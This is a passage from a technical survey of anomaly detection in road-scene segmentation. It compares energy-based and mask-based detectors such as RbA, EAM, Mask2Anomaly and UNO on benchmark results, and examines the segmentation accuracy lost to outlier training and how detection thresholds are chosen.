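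On Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, the frozen network's energy had an average precision of 31.0%. The classification alone reached 57.5%, the corrected energy alone 47.9%, and the two combined 70.9%. Training the head on Cityscapes void pixels instead of patches gave only 47.3%.

The table shows AP / FPR95 in percent on the hidden Fishyscapes test images. All these results date from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

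| Method | Outliers | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | COCO objects | 44.2 / 7.6 | 92.4 / 1.7 |
| DenseHybrid | ADE20K objects | 43.9 / 6.2 | 72.3 / 5.5 |
| PEBAL with balanced loss | COCO objects | 51.8 / 3.8 | 94.6 / 1.0 |
| SLEEG | street patches | 59.7 / 6.7 | 68.9 / 10.5 |

SLEEG has the highest AP on real objects and the lowest on the pasted objects in Static. Tu and colleagues attribute the other methods' strong Static results to the similarity between COCO objects and the Pascal VOC objects used in that test.

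### Energy methods since 2024

Newer detectors have overtaken these methods on the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. On the obstacle track, DenseHybrid has an AP of 87.1% and an FPR95 of 0.2%, compared with 95.1% and 0.08% for the best detector in the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues. PEBAL's AP is only 5.0%. On the anomaly track, DenseHybrid was well ahead of its rivals in 2022, with an AP of 78.0% and an FPR95 of 9.8%, but the 2026 method by He and colleagues has an AP about 17 points higher.

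Newer methods still use these ideas. RbA, the leading obstacle detector in the survey, also trains its network to give outliers lower scores for the known classes, but its network is mask-based. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024) combines a learned outlier estimate with the confidence of a segmentation network, much as DenseHybrid does. It builds on a large pretrained model and leaves that model's features unchanged. Shoeb and colleagues list it with an AP of 94.4% and an FPR95 of 0.1% on the obstacle track. Because the pretrained model is much stronger than DenseHybrid's network, the higher score is little evidence of which ratio is better.

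*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines energy and entropy in one score and adds a loss that widens the energy gap between outliers and the known pixels most easily mistaken for them. The paper also introduces ComsAmy, a test set of 468 web images, 218 of which show conditions such as night, fog, snow or sandstorms. Adding the method to existing detectors improved AP by about 5% and FPR95 by about 10% on average across ComsAmy and older test sets. The method also uses new outliers from an image generator, so the gain does not come from the loss alone.

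*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) scores pixels without outlier training. It combines energy with a ratio that describes the geometry of the network's features, using only known validation data to put the two on a common scale.

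## Mask-based networks and their built-in no-object class

All the losses described so far were designed for networks that classify each pixel separately. Many of the strongest detectors since 2023 instead use mask-based networks, which divide the image into regions and classify each region as a whole. Their classifiers include a "no object" class even before any outlier training.

### Queries, masks and "no object"

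*Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov, 2021) introduced this design as MaskFormer. The network computes a feature vector for every pixel. It also has a fixed set of queries, often 100, which are learned vectors. A transformer module updates each query with information from the image, and each query then produces two outputs. The first is a mask, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that is high if the pixel belongs to the query's region. The second is a single list of probabilities for the whole region, covering the known classes and "no object".

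*Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) improved the design by limiting each query to the image features inside the region it has predicted so far. The resulting network, Mask2Former, is the basis of the four main detectors in this section: RbA, EAM, Mask2Anomaly and UNO.

To label a pixel $x$, the network adds up the class probabilities of all queries, weighted by their masks:

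$$L_k(x) = \sum_{i} p_i(k)\, m_i(x),$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the probability that query $i$ gives to class $k$ and $m_i(x)$ is its mask value at the pixel. The pixel gets the known class with the highest score. "No object" does not take part in this comparison, so even a mattress still gets a known label. But the scores of the known classes don't have to add up to one, as they do with softmax.

Suppose there are only two known classes, road and car, and three queries. One pixel shows asphalt and the other a mattress.

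| Query | Road | Car | No object | Mask at asphalt | Mask at mattress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The asphalt pixel scores 0.97 for road and 0.02 for car. The mattress pixel scores 0.08 for each, with car ahead by less than 0.01, so it is labeled "car" even though the two scores add up to only 0.16. With a softmax over road and car, they would have to add up to 1. The total is low because the only mask that covers the mattress belongs to a "no object" query. It would also be low if no mask covered the mattress.

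The probability of "no object" is a poor anomaly score by itself because a high value usually means only that a query is unused. For each image, training matches every known class present with the query that fits it best and trains all the remaining queries to predict "no object". With 100 queries and 19 classes, at least 81 queries are trained this way in every image. RbA, EAM and Mask2Anomaly compute their scores from the known classes instead.

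Ordinary training also penalises masks for covering void pixels, as Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) note in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*. A per-pixel network skips those pixels in its loss, but a mask for "road" has a target of zero everywhere outside the road, including on void. A Mask2Former network trained only on Cityscapes has therefore already learned something from the dataset's void objects, such as bins, prams and street lights. When these papers compare results with and without outliers, the networks without added outliers have still been trained on void objects.

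This built-in advantage is not enough to detect unknown objects reliably. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, which presents Mask2Anomaly, reports an object-level F1 of 4.8% for plain Mask2Former on the obstacle track, below the 6.3% of the old softmax baseline. Grcić and colleagues examined the strongest mask value at each unknown pixel in Fishyscapes Lost and Found and found that many pixels lay outside every mask, but many others had a high value in one. If the network includes a mattress in the road mask and classifies that mask as road with high confidence, the mattress pixels get road scores as high as those of real asphalt.

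### Scoring pixels on a kerb

The simplest anomaly score for a mask network is the negative of the highest known-class score. It has the same weakness at borders as softmax. On a kerb, the road and sidewalk masks might each have a value of 0.5, so neither class scores above 0.5 and the pixel gets a high anomaly score.

RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the class scores instead of taking the highest. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *RbA*, found that individual queries specialise in individual classes. When they switched off every query except the one for a given class, the network still segmented most classes as well as before. Only rare classes such as train, truck and bus suffered. They therefore treat the network as 19 separate yes-or-no classifiers and define an unknown pixel as one that gets "no" from all of them:

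$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh L_k(x).$$

The function tanh squashes each class score to a value below one.

EAM, the method of Grcić and colleagues, scores each region before combining them. It takes the highest known-class probability of each query, reverses its sign and adds up the results, weighted by the masks:

$$\text{EAM}(x) = -\sum_i m_i(x)\, \max_k p_i(k).$$

The table applies the three scores to the earlier example and to a kerb pixel where two masks each have a value of 0.5, one classified with certainty as road and the other as sidewalk. A score closer to zero more strongly suggests an unknown object.

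| Pixel | Highest class score, negated | RbA | EAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | −0.97 | −0.77 | −0.98 |
| Kerb | −0.50 | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Mattress | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

RbA and EAM both give the kerb a slightly lower anomaly score than plain asphalt. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, Grcić and colleagues found that using EAM instead of the highest class score lowered FPR95 from 28.0% to 20.5% and raised AP by less than one point. This is roughly what we would expect from the kerb example, with fewer false alarms on borders and little change in the ranking of the most anomalous pixels.

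### Four ways to train on outliers

RbA's outlier training pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes images and adds a squared hinge loss on their pixels:

$$\big(\max(0,\, 5 - \text{RbA}(x))\big)^2.$$

The RbA score cannot rise above zero, so this loss never falls below 25. Unlike the energy hinge loss, it keeps pushing the known-class scores down no matter how low they already are. Nayal and colleagues train only the final layers that produce the masks and classes, about 0.21% of the network's weights, partly to protect accuracy on the known classes. They use objects from 300 COCO photographs and train for 2,000 steps. *Supplementary Material for RbA* (2023) reports that training the whole network instead lowered AP on RoadAnomaly from 85.4% to 76.0%, but raised it on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 70.8% to 73.9%.

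Grcić and colleagues train EAM with only the usual mask loss. They paste objects from ADE20K into the street images and label them void, so the loss trains the network to exclude them from every mask. The source of the pasted material made little difference to AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found: 81.5% with ADE20K objects, 80.6% with patches from a normalizing flow and 77.0% with square patches from other street images. The street patches produced more false alarms, with an FPR95 of 10.1% compared with 4.2% for ADE20K objects.

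Mask2Anomaly uses one minus the highest class score, $s$, and a contrastive loss that separates known pixels from pasted COCO objects. Training pushes $s$ towards zero on known pixels and above 0.75 on outliers. If the network confidently labels an outlier as road, with an $s$ of 0.05, the loss is half the square of the 0.70 shortfall, or about 0.25. An outlier with an $s$ of 0.92 adds nothing. (The printed formula uses the negated class score in place of $s$, which would penalise correct confident labels, against the paper's stated aim.)

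Mask2Former's queries attend only to the region they have predicted, so they can miss an unknown object in the background. Mask2Anomaly lets them attend to the rest of the image as well. After scoring, it also sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently predicts sky, buildings, vegetation or any other background class except road. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the full method had an AP of 69.4% and an FPR95 of 9.5%. Without the contrastive outlier training, AP was 35.1% and FPR95 was 87.1%. Without the background filter, AP was almost the same but FPR95 was 24.1%.

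Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, criticize this filter for assuming that unknown objects appear only on the road. It could, for example, discard a deer that the network had classified as part of the vegetation behind it.

Their own method, UNO, brings the void class into a mask network. It keeps "no object" for idle queries and adds a separate class for outliers, which it trains on pasted objects. The anomaly score is

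$$\text{UNO}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,\big(p_i(\text{outlier}) - \max_k p_i(k)\big),$$

where $k$ runs over the known classes. A region with 85% for the outlier class and 10% for its likeliest known class contributes 0.75 to the score of a pixel fully inside it. An ordinary road region with 98% for road contributes about −0.98. An object that looks like nothing in the training outliers can still stand out because its known-class probabilities are low.

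Delić and colleagues tested the two parts separately, with generated patches and with ADE20K objects as outliers. The figures are AP / FPR95 in percent.

| Outliers | Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Known classes only | 71.9 / 8.0 | 70.4 / 9.4 |
| | Outlier class only | 26.6 / 91.1 | 54.2 / 72.3 |
| | Both | 74.5 / 6.9 | 82.4 / 9.2 |
| ADE20K | Known classes only | 74.1 / 4.5 | 66.2 / 8.0 |
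| | Outlier class only | 69.0 / 1.6 | 80.4 / 19.8 |
| | Both | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.5 / 7.4 |

The outlier class is nearly useless by itself after training on abstract patches, but it still improves the combined score. When trained on real objects, it becomes a good detector by itself. The known-class part of the score raises false alarms along borders, while the outlier class sometimes raises them on whole known objects.

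In another experiment, Delić and colleagues trained UNO on pasted pieces of sea and tested it on pasted chairs. It reached 82.3% AP on the chairs, while a network without outlier training reached 11.9%. Sea and chairs have little in common except that both were pasted in, so this may be another case of shortcut learning. Testing on real chairs on a road would have been better.

### The obstacle track with and without outliers

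According to the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training raises RbA's AP on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track from 87.9% to 95.1% and lowers its FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. On a road area of 820,000 pixels, that reduces the number of pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles from about 27,000 to 650. But the network with outlier training also has a larger backbone and was trained on additional street images. The results from Nayal and colleagues and the supplement separate the effects of these changes. Swin-B and Swin-L are the smaller and larger versions of the same transformer backbone.

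| RbA network | AP | FPR95 | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Cityscapes, no outliers | 87.8% | 3.3% | 50.4% |
| The same, with COCO outliers | 91.8% | 0.5% | 60.9% |
| The same, with Mapillary Vistas street images too | 93.7% | 0.15% | – |
| The same, with Swin-L | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% |

Outliers account for four of the seven points in AP and for most of the drop in FPR95. The last row has the best pixel scores, but its object F1 is lower than that of the smaller network trained on Cityscapes and COCO outliers.

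EAM's gain looks far larger, with AP rising from 66.9% to 92.9% and FPR95 falling from 17.9% to 0.5%. Again, only the network trained with outliers also learned from Mapillary images, and Grcić and colleagues do not report the effect of the outliers alone. On the anomaly track, EAM without outliers had an FPR95 of 93.9%, almost as bad as flagging pixels at random, but at 90% recall its false positive rate was only 20%. The network had confidently given known labels to a small share of the unknown pixels, and detecting those required a threshold so low that it also flagged nearly all the known pixels. With outliers and the extra street images, FPR95 fell to 4.1%.

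UNO has no published obstacle-track result without outliers, but its comparison of outlier sources uses the same pretrained network throughout. On the obstacle track, AP was 89.0% and FPR95 was 0.6% with generated patches, compared with 93.2% and 0.2% with ADE20K objects. On the anomaly track, AP was nearly the same, at 96.1% with patches and 96.3% with objects.

### Whole objects change the ranking

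Shoeb and colleagues' survey lists six detectors with an AP of at least 92% on the obstacle track, all trained on outliers. Four of them use Mask2Former. The other two are the likelihood-ratio method from the previous section, listed as UEM, and a detector listed as LR.

| Detector | Uses Mask2Former | AP | FPR95 | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | yes | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% |
| UEM | no | 94.4% | 0.10% | 43.3% |
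| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.2% | 0.20% | 68.2% |
| UNO | yes | 93.2% | 0.16% | 77.7% |
| EAM | yes | 92.9% | 0.52% | 75.6% |
| LR | no | 92.0% | 0.20% | 78.4% |

The AP scores lie within about three points of each other, while the F1 scores vary by 35. Ranked by F1 instead of AP, RbA drops from first to fifth and LR rises from last to first. F1 is probably the better guide here because a vehicle has to brake for or steer around whole objects, although F1 depends on the threshold the benchmark uses.

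Among the mask-based detectors, EAM and UNO have the highest F1. They score each region and then spread that score over its pixels, whereas RbA and Mask2Anomaly first combine the class scores at each pixel. Scoring regions first could produce patches with fewer holes and specks, which might explain the higher F1. The table can't confirm this because the four detectors also differ in their backbones, street images and outliers.

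### Large backbones and a single architecture

The best versions of RbA, EAM and UNO all use Swin-L, which has about 200 million weights, so their performance may come mostly from the large backbone, with little added by the masks. Grcić and colleagues tested this without outlier training by replacing the mask module with an ordinary per-pixel classifier. The figures are AP / FPR95 in percent on the Fishyscapes validation images.

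| Backbone | Classifier | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | per pixel | 1.3 / 64.0 | 9.0 / 42.9 |
| | masks (EAM) | 20.8 / 22.7 | 36.7 / 23.8 |
| Swin-L | per pixel | 2.5 / 56.7 | 11.5 / 34.8 |
| | masks (EAM) | 52.0 / 20.5 | 87.3 / 2.1 |

The large backbone barely helped the per-pixel classifier, but it more than doubled AP for the mask network. Changing the number of masks to 19, one for each known class, lowered AP on Lost and Found from 52.0% to 33.5%.

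Nayal and colleagues found that outlier training improved RbA with all five backbones they tried. On RoadAnomaly, it raised AP from 38.1% to 61.9% with the convolutional ResNet-101 and from 78.5% to 85.4% with Swin-B. ResNet-101 gained more, but even with outlier training its AP was well below that of Swin-B without it.

A mask-based detector can work well without a huge backbone. Mask2Anomaly uses a frozen ResNet-50 and trains only 23 million weights, yet it is close to the leaders on the obstacle track. With its wider attention but no outlier training, it reached 32.4% AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, slightly above the 31.0% of a plain Mask2Former with a larger transformer backbone and three times as many trained weights.

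Moving an older method to Mask2Former doesn't always improve it. When Nayal and colleagues did this, PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly rose from about 45% to 79.0%, but DenseHybrid's AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found fell from 63.8% to 36.9%. They retrained only the final layers and used their own outlier settings, which may not have suited DenseHybrid.

The results of LR and UEM show that Mask2Former isn't necessary for strong detection. RbA performs worse on the filtered Lost and Found images than on the obstacle track. All four mask-based detectors depend on the network not classifying an unknown object as a known one. The supplement shows RbA missing tractors and boats that resemble known vehicles, distant animals that it classifies as pedestrians, and a toy car on the road that it confidently labels "car".

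*Maskomaly* (2023) extends the idea of unclaimed regions and needs no outlier training. It treats a pixel as unknown if it lies outside the masks of all known classes, and gives a fixed low score to places where two known masks overlap, which keeps many borders from being marked as unknown. According to Delić and colleagues, it also uses masks that happen to specialise in unknown objects. Its AP on the anomaly track is 93.4%, higher than RbA's 90.9% with COCO outliers. But finding the specialised masks requires labelled images of unknown objects, so the method still depends on such examples at a later stage.

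Newer work also uses models trained on images and text. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) combines Mask2Anomaly's network with MaskCLIP, which uses such a model to label parts of an image from written class names. However, UNO (2024) still has a slightly higher AP on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks than the 2026 vision-language method by He and colleagues.

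## How much segmentation accuracy is lost, and why

A network trained on outliers can label ordinary objects less accurately for two reasons. First, the training changes its weights, so it may label a rider as a pedestrian where it was previously correct. Second, any known pixel that scores above the anomaly threshold is labeled "unknown", even if the network still ranks the right class first. Most papers report only the first effect, as the change in mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images. Tests on the simulated dataset StreetHazards cover both effects, and there the false "unknown" labels reduced accuracy several times more than retraining did.

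### Accuracy before and after outlier training

*Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier work on the detector of the same name and reports its accuracy before and after outlier training. The table compares this result with those of other methods that retrain the segmentation network on auxiliary outliers. All figures are mIoU in percent, and a dash means the paper gives only the change.

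| Method | Network | Measured by | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy training | DeepLabv3+ | Chan and colleagues | 90 | 89 | −1 |
| Entropy training | DualGCN | Chan and colleagues | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Entropy training | DINOv2 | Shoeb and colleagues | 83 | about 81 | about −2 |
| Entropy training | – | Shoeb and colleagues | – | – | −1.6 |
| PEBAL | DeepLabv3+, two versions | Tian and colleagues | 80.3 and 90.3 | – | −0.2 to −0.7 |
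| PEBAL | Mask2Former | Nayal and colleagues | 82.25 | 75.32 | −6.9 |
| DenseHybrid | Mask2Former | Nayal and colleagues | 82.25 | 80.27 | −2.0 |
| RbA | Mask2Former | Nayal and colleagues | 82.25 | 82.20 | −0.05 |
| RbA | – | Shoeb and colleagues | – | – | −2.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | modified Mask2Former | Rai and colleagues | 80.45 | 78.88 | −1.6 |

Most of the losses are between one and three points, far less than the ten-point drop in the Fishyscapes experiment with a void class. The two entropy-training results from Shoeb and colleagues may come from the same run, since 1.6 rounds to 2.

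Grcić and colleagues report 81.0% on Cityscapes for DenseHybrid on its original network after training, but they give no figure for the network before training. Tian and colleagues list a public DeepLabv3+ network with the same backbone at 81.8%. If Grcić and colleagues started from that network, the loss was 0.8 points.

Design changes made along with the outlier training affect two of the other results. Rai and colleagues point out that Mask2Anomaly, at 78.88%, is still 1.46 points above a plain Mask2Former, but the improvement comes from the wider attention they added. With that attention and no outlier training, the model reaches 80.45%, so the outlier training removed about half of the gain.

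A design change had already lowered RbA's accuracy to the 82.25% in the "before" column, so the 0.05-point loss understates how much accuracy was given up for detection. Mask2Former normally refines its queries with nine transformer decoder layers. Nayal and colleagues kept only one, because more layers improved mIoU but made detection worse.

### Why other researchers measure larger losses

The developers of PEBAL and RbA report much smaller losses than researchers who tested the methods later. One reason is that developers look for settings that preserve accuracy. For RbA, Nayal and colleagues compared four choices of which layers to update and chose the final mask and class layers, which reduced accuracy by 0.05 points. The loss was 0.7 points when they updated the pixel decoder, which computes the features of each pixel, 1.4 points for the whole network and 2.0 points for the transformer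 decoder. They chose between these options using the same Cityscapes validation images on which they measured the 0.05-point loss, so some of the advantage may be luck.

Shoeb and colleagues report that RbA lost 2.5 points but do not say which layers they updated. If they trained more than the final layers, the loss is close to what Nayal and colleagues saw when they did the same.

The 6.9-point loss for PEBAL may be too high because Nayal and colleagues had less reason to search for the best settings for PEBAL than for RbA. Tian and colleagues designed PEBAL for a per-pixel network and set its energy margins at −12 and −6. In Mask2Former, a pixel's class scores usually lie between 0 and 1. A pixel with a score of 1 for road and 0 for the other 18 classes has an energy of −3.0, and a pixel with a score of 0 for all 19 has an energy of −2.9. The original margins make little sense on such a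 narrow scale, so anyone who moves PEBAL to Mask2Former has to find new settings.

The one-point loss that Chan and colleagues report is also weak evidence about accuracy on new streets, because their network had probably trained on the validation images. According to the supplement by Tian and colleagues, both groups used the same 90.3% network, which was trained on a non-standard division of Cityscapes that held out Mönchengladbach, Strasbourg and Stuttgart. The standard validation images come from Frankfurt, Münster and Lindau. A public version trained on the standard division scores only 81.8%, though it also lacks two improvements to the training method.

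DualGCN's segmentation accuracy fell four points from a more typical 80%. This drop gets less attention than DeepLabv3+'s one-point drop because Chan and colleagues treat DeepLabv3+ as their main network.

Like the void-class experiment, this before-and-after comparison has no control, which here would be the original network given the same extra training on Cityscapes without outliers.

### What causes the drop

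Nayal and colleagues came closest to such a control in an experiment where they changed only how often they pasted an outlier into a street image. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The network's mIoU was 82.25% before fine-tuning.

| Chance of pasting an outlier | mIoU on Cityscapes | AP on RoadAnomaly | FPR95 on RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.28 | 84.3 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 82.15 | 85.5 | 7.2 |
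| 20% | 81.54 | 85.7 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 81.27 | 85.0 | 9.2 |

Accuracy falls steadily as outliers become more frequent, by about one point in total. Runs at the same setting varied by less than 0.1, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Doubling the frequency has about the same effect as doubling the weight $\lambda$ on the outlier loss, because the loss then applies to twice as many images.

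Going from 10% to 20% raises AP by 0.3 points but lowers mIoU by 0.6 points and makes FPR95 slightly worse. At 40%, all three measures are worse than at 10%. A developer who looked only at AP would choose 20%, accepting the loss in mIoU for a very small gain in AP.

Accuracy probably falls because the segmentation loss and the outlier loss act on the same weights. Suppose a pixel on a worn sidewalk has logits of 6.0 for sidewalk and 5.5 for road. The network mistakes some pasted cardboard boxes for sidewalk, so the outlier loss lowers the sidewalk logit wherever the features resemble those boxes. If the sidewalk logit falls by 0.8 and the road logit by 0.1, the network labels the pixel road, at 5.4 against 5.2. A pixel with logits of 10 for sidewalk and 4 for road would keep its label. The segmentation loss pushes the first pixel back toward sidewalk, but it has to balance that pixel against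 all the others that depend on the same weights.

The comparison of network parts fits this explanation. Surprisingly, updating only the transformer decoder and final layers, which together hold less than 2% of the weights, lowered accuracy more than updating the whole network. The choice of weights to update evidently matters more than their number. The decoder shapes the queries, and each query determines the class of a whole region, so a small change to the decoder could relabel many pixels.

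Mask2Anomaly's loss of 1.6 points is about what one would expect from these experiments. Rai and colleagues used outliers with a probability of 20%, twice the rate Nayal and colleagues settled on, and trained all the layers after the frozen backbone.

Outliers that look like known objects should reduce segmentation accuracy more than others. Mask2Anomaly misses trailers and carriages because they resemble cars and buses. Training a model to flag trailers means lowering its vehicle scores for features that buses share. Filtering the COCO photographs avoids the worst conflicts, but a bench or refrigerator can still have the texture of a wall. The evidence for this cause is indirect, because the experiments above vary the number of outliers and the layers trained, but not how closely the outliers resemble known classes.

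The results give little support to Tian and colleagues' argument that whole photographs harm accuracy on the known classes because they lack street context. Starting from the same network, which scored 90.3%, Chan and colleagues lost at most one point with whole photographs, while Tian and colleagues lost at most 0.7 points with pasted objects. This small difference could be due entirely to Tian and colleagues updating only the network's last block.

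The effects of loss weight and training length on accuracy are hard to judge from Chan and colleagues' two networks. DeepLabv3+ trained for four epochs with an outlier weight of 0.9 and lost a point of mIoU. DualGCN, the smaller network, trained for 11 epochs with a weight of 0.25 and a tenth of the learning rate, but lost four points. Longer training may have contributed, but so may the network's size. Grcić and colleagues note that researchers often attribute the drop to anomaly detection taking up network capacity, and a smaller network has less spare capacity. For DeepLabv3+, Chan and colleagues found that the drop in mIoU leveled off during training, and that mIoU at the end was in the same range as when detection was best.

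Some of these effects may help the known classes. After outlier training, Chan and colleagues' networks gave more confident predictions on ordinary pixels and less confident ones on unknown pixels. The researchers suggest that outliers can act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. The 5% setting in the table, which lost no accuracy, is consistent with this. Outlier training therefore does not always reduce accuracy, though it often does.

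### What an average over 19 classes can hide

A 1.6-point drop in mIoU over 19 classes is a total loss of about 30 points in per-class IoU. If every class lost 1.6 points, a driver would hardly notice the difference in the label map. The mIoU would fall by the same amount if the rider class alone dropped from 65% to 35%.

Gains in other classes can hide even more of such a loss. If the other 18 classes each improved by one point while the rider class lost 30, mIoU would fall by only 0.6 points, which is within the range that Tian and colleagues call marginal. The averages give no evidence that this happened, but they can't rule it out.

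Rare classes are the most likely to lose accuracy. They have few training pixels to counteract the outlier loss, and in Mask2Former the queries for trains, trucks and buses depend more on other queries than the queries for common classes do. Missing a rider entirely is a more serious error than blurring the border between a wall and a fence, but both lower mIoU in the same way.

Cityscapes results may also understate the loss, because the validation images show the same kinds of streets, through the same camera, as the training images. In the Fishyscapes experiment, the maximum-entropy network, which was trained on void pixels, lost little accuracy on Cityscapes but almost ten points on the harder images. The network may have differed from the baseline in other ways too, but its result gives reason to doubt that a one-point loss on Cityscapes stays at one point elsewhere.

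### Known pixels that lose their label

Ordinary mIoU takes no account of the anomaly threshold. Grcić and colleagues therefore introduced open-set mIoU, which scores the label map after the detector has replaced every flagged pixel's label with "unknown". With $K$ known classes, "unknown" is label $K+1$. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels that belong to class $i$ and receive label $j$, the score for a known class $k$ is

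$$\text{open-IoU}_k = \frac{n_{kk}}{n_{kk} + \sum_{i \neq k} n_{ik} + \sum_{i \neq k} n_{ki}},$$

where both sums run over all $K+1$ labels. The first sum now includes unknown objects that the detector missed and the network labelled as class $k$. The second includes pixels of class $k$ that the detector wrongly flagged. The final score averages only the $K$ known classes, so with a perfect detector it equals ordinary mIoU.

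In the earlier example, a network finds 900 of 1,000 person pixels and wrongly labels 100 others as person, for a score of 82%. Suppose the detector flags 50 of those 900 pixels as unknown. It also misses a mannequin on the road, and the network labels 60 of the mannequin's pixels as person. The score falls to 850 divided by 1,160, or 73%, although the network's weights have not changed.

Calculating this score requires a test set with labels for both the known classes and the unknown objects. Grcić and colleagues used StreetHazards, which has 12 known classes and 1,500 test images with unusual objects inserted by a driving simulator. They set the threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels. The rows below are selected from their table, which also includes older detectors, and all figures are in percent. The last two rows come from an earlier method by Bevandić's group that uses a separate branch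 of the network to estimate whether a pixel is an outlier.

| Anomaly score | Outlier training | Ordinary mIoU | Open-set mIoU | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 65.0 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| Largest logit | no | 65.0 | 41.2 | 22.5 |
| Energy | yes | 63.3 | 42.7 | 18.2 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 61.7 | 43.8 | 17.7 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 63.0 | 45.8 | 13.0 |
| Outlier branch alone | yes | 66.6 | 33.9 | 56.2 |
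| Outlier branch with softmax | yes | 66.6 | 43.6 | 30.9 |

DenseHybrid's ordinary mIoU is two points below that of the network without outlier training. Applying the anomaly threshold lowers it by another 17 points. The network without outlier training loses 24 points when the largest logit is the anomaly score and 30 when softmax is, so DenseHybrid's final mIoU is higher by 4.6 and 10.7 points respectively. If the vehicle acts on the anomaly score at this threshold, outlier training improves the labels of the known classes overall.

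Outlier exposure has the lowest ordinary mIoU in the table but the second-highest open-set mIoU. The outlier branch alone has the highest ordinary mIoU, but its open-set mIoU is the lowest because it flags more than half of all known pixels as unknown. Combining it with softmax raises its open-set mIoU by almost ten points without changing its ordinary mIoU.

Most of DenseHybrid's 17-point loss must come from false flags, since the detector misses only about 5% of unknown pixels. If 13% of the pixels in every class were falsely flagged, each class would keep at least 87% of its ordinary score, and the average would be about 55% or higher. The actual average is 45.8%, which suggests that false flags affect some classes much more than others. The thresholds may also flag more than 13% in practice, because Grcić and colleagues chose them on other images, and this could explain part of the difference.

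*Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021), the earlier paper by Bevandić's group that describes the combined score, reports that models with outlier detection perform comparably to ordinary ones. However, its StreetHazards evaluation ignores the pixels of unknown objects, so missing those objects does not lower the measured accuracy. At a 95% threshold, too few objects are missed to explain the drop from 66.6% to 43.6%, so the earlier paper's more favourable result is more likely due to a less demanding threshold.

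Mask-based networks have since narrowed the gap. Rai and colleagues report that Mask2Anomaly's open-set score on StreetHazards is 30% better than that of the best competing method. If this means 30% above DenseHybrid's 45.8%, the score is about 60%. Part of the improvement probably comes from their network's larger backbone. They also found that RbA kept high ordinary accuracy on StreetHazards but scored poorly on the open-set measure, although it had lost almost no accuracy on Cityscapes.

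Open-set mIoU treats all false flags alike, but their effects on driving differ. A vehicle still has a reason to brake if the detector flags a pedestrian as unknown, but it may brake for nothing if the detector flags a patch of empty road. A system could also keep the original class label alongside the flag, so that the planner receives "probably a person, but unusual."

### Choosing a threshold without real unknown objects

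Developers need labelled unknown objects to find the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels. StreetHazards has test images from two simulated towns, and Grcić and colleagues set the threshold on one town before scoring the other. This is fairer than setting it on the same images being scored, but both towns come from the same simulator. Even within that simulator, softmax scored 32.7% in one town and 40.2% in the other, while DenseHybrid's two scores were within a point of each other, so its threshold may carry over better to new streets.

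A threshold set using pasted objects, which developers can produce in any number, would be too strict for real obstacles. After Chan and colleagues' entropy training, three quarters of the pixels in pasted Fishyscapes objects had a normalised entropy above 0.71. In Lost and Found, which contains real obstacles, half the obstacle pixels were below 0.59. A threshold of 0.71 would therefore catch fewer than half of those pixels.

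Chan and colleagues also chose a threshold using only known classes. They lowered it until the flags began to hurt accuracy on Cityscapes, accepting a loss of up to one point. With normalised entropy, mIoU hardly changed down to a threshold of 0.3 but fell noticeably at 0.2. This method limits false flags in familiar streets, but it doesn't measure how many unknown objects the detector will find. A new city or camera could also raise the scores of ordinary pixels above the chosen threshold.

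Small changes in the threshold can have large effects. The figures below are for the entropy-trained DeepLabv3+ network on Lost and Found, before Chan and colleagues apply their filter for false detections.

| Threshold | Road pixels wrongly flagged | False detections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14% | 17,000 | 127 |
| 0.3 | 0.30% | 8,068 | 191 |
| 0.4 | 0.11% | 4,035 | 289 |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 1,215 | 415 |

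Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 finds another 64 objects but wrongly flags seven times as many road pixels. If the road fills 15% of a two-megapixel image, the number of wrongly flagged pixels rises from about 950 to about 6,700 per frame. Raising the threshold to 0.4 instead halves the false detections but misses 98 more objects.

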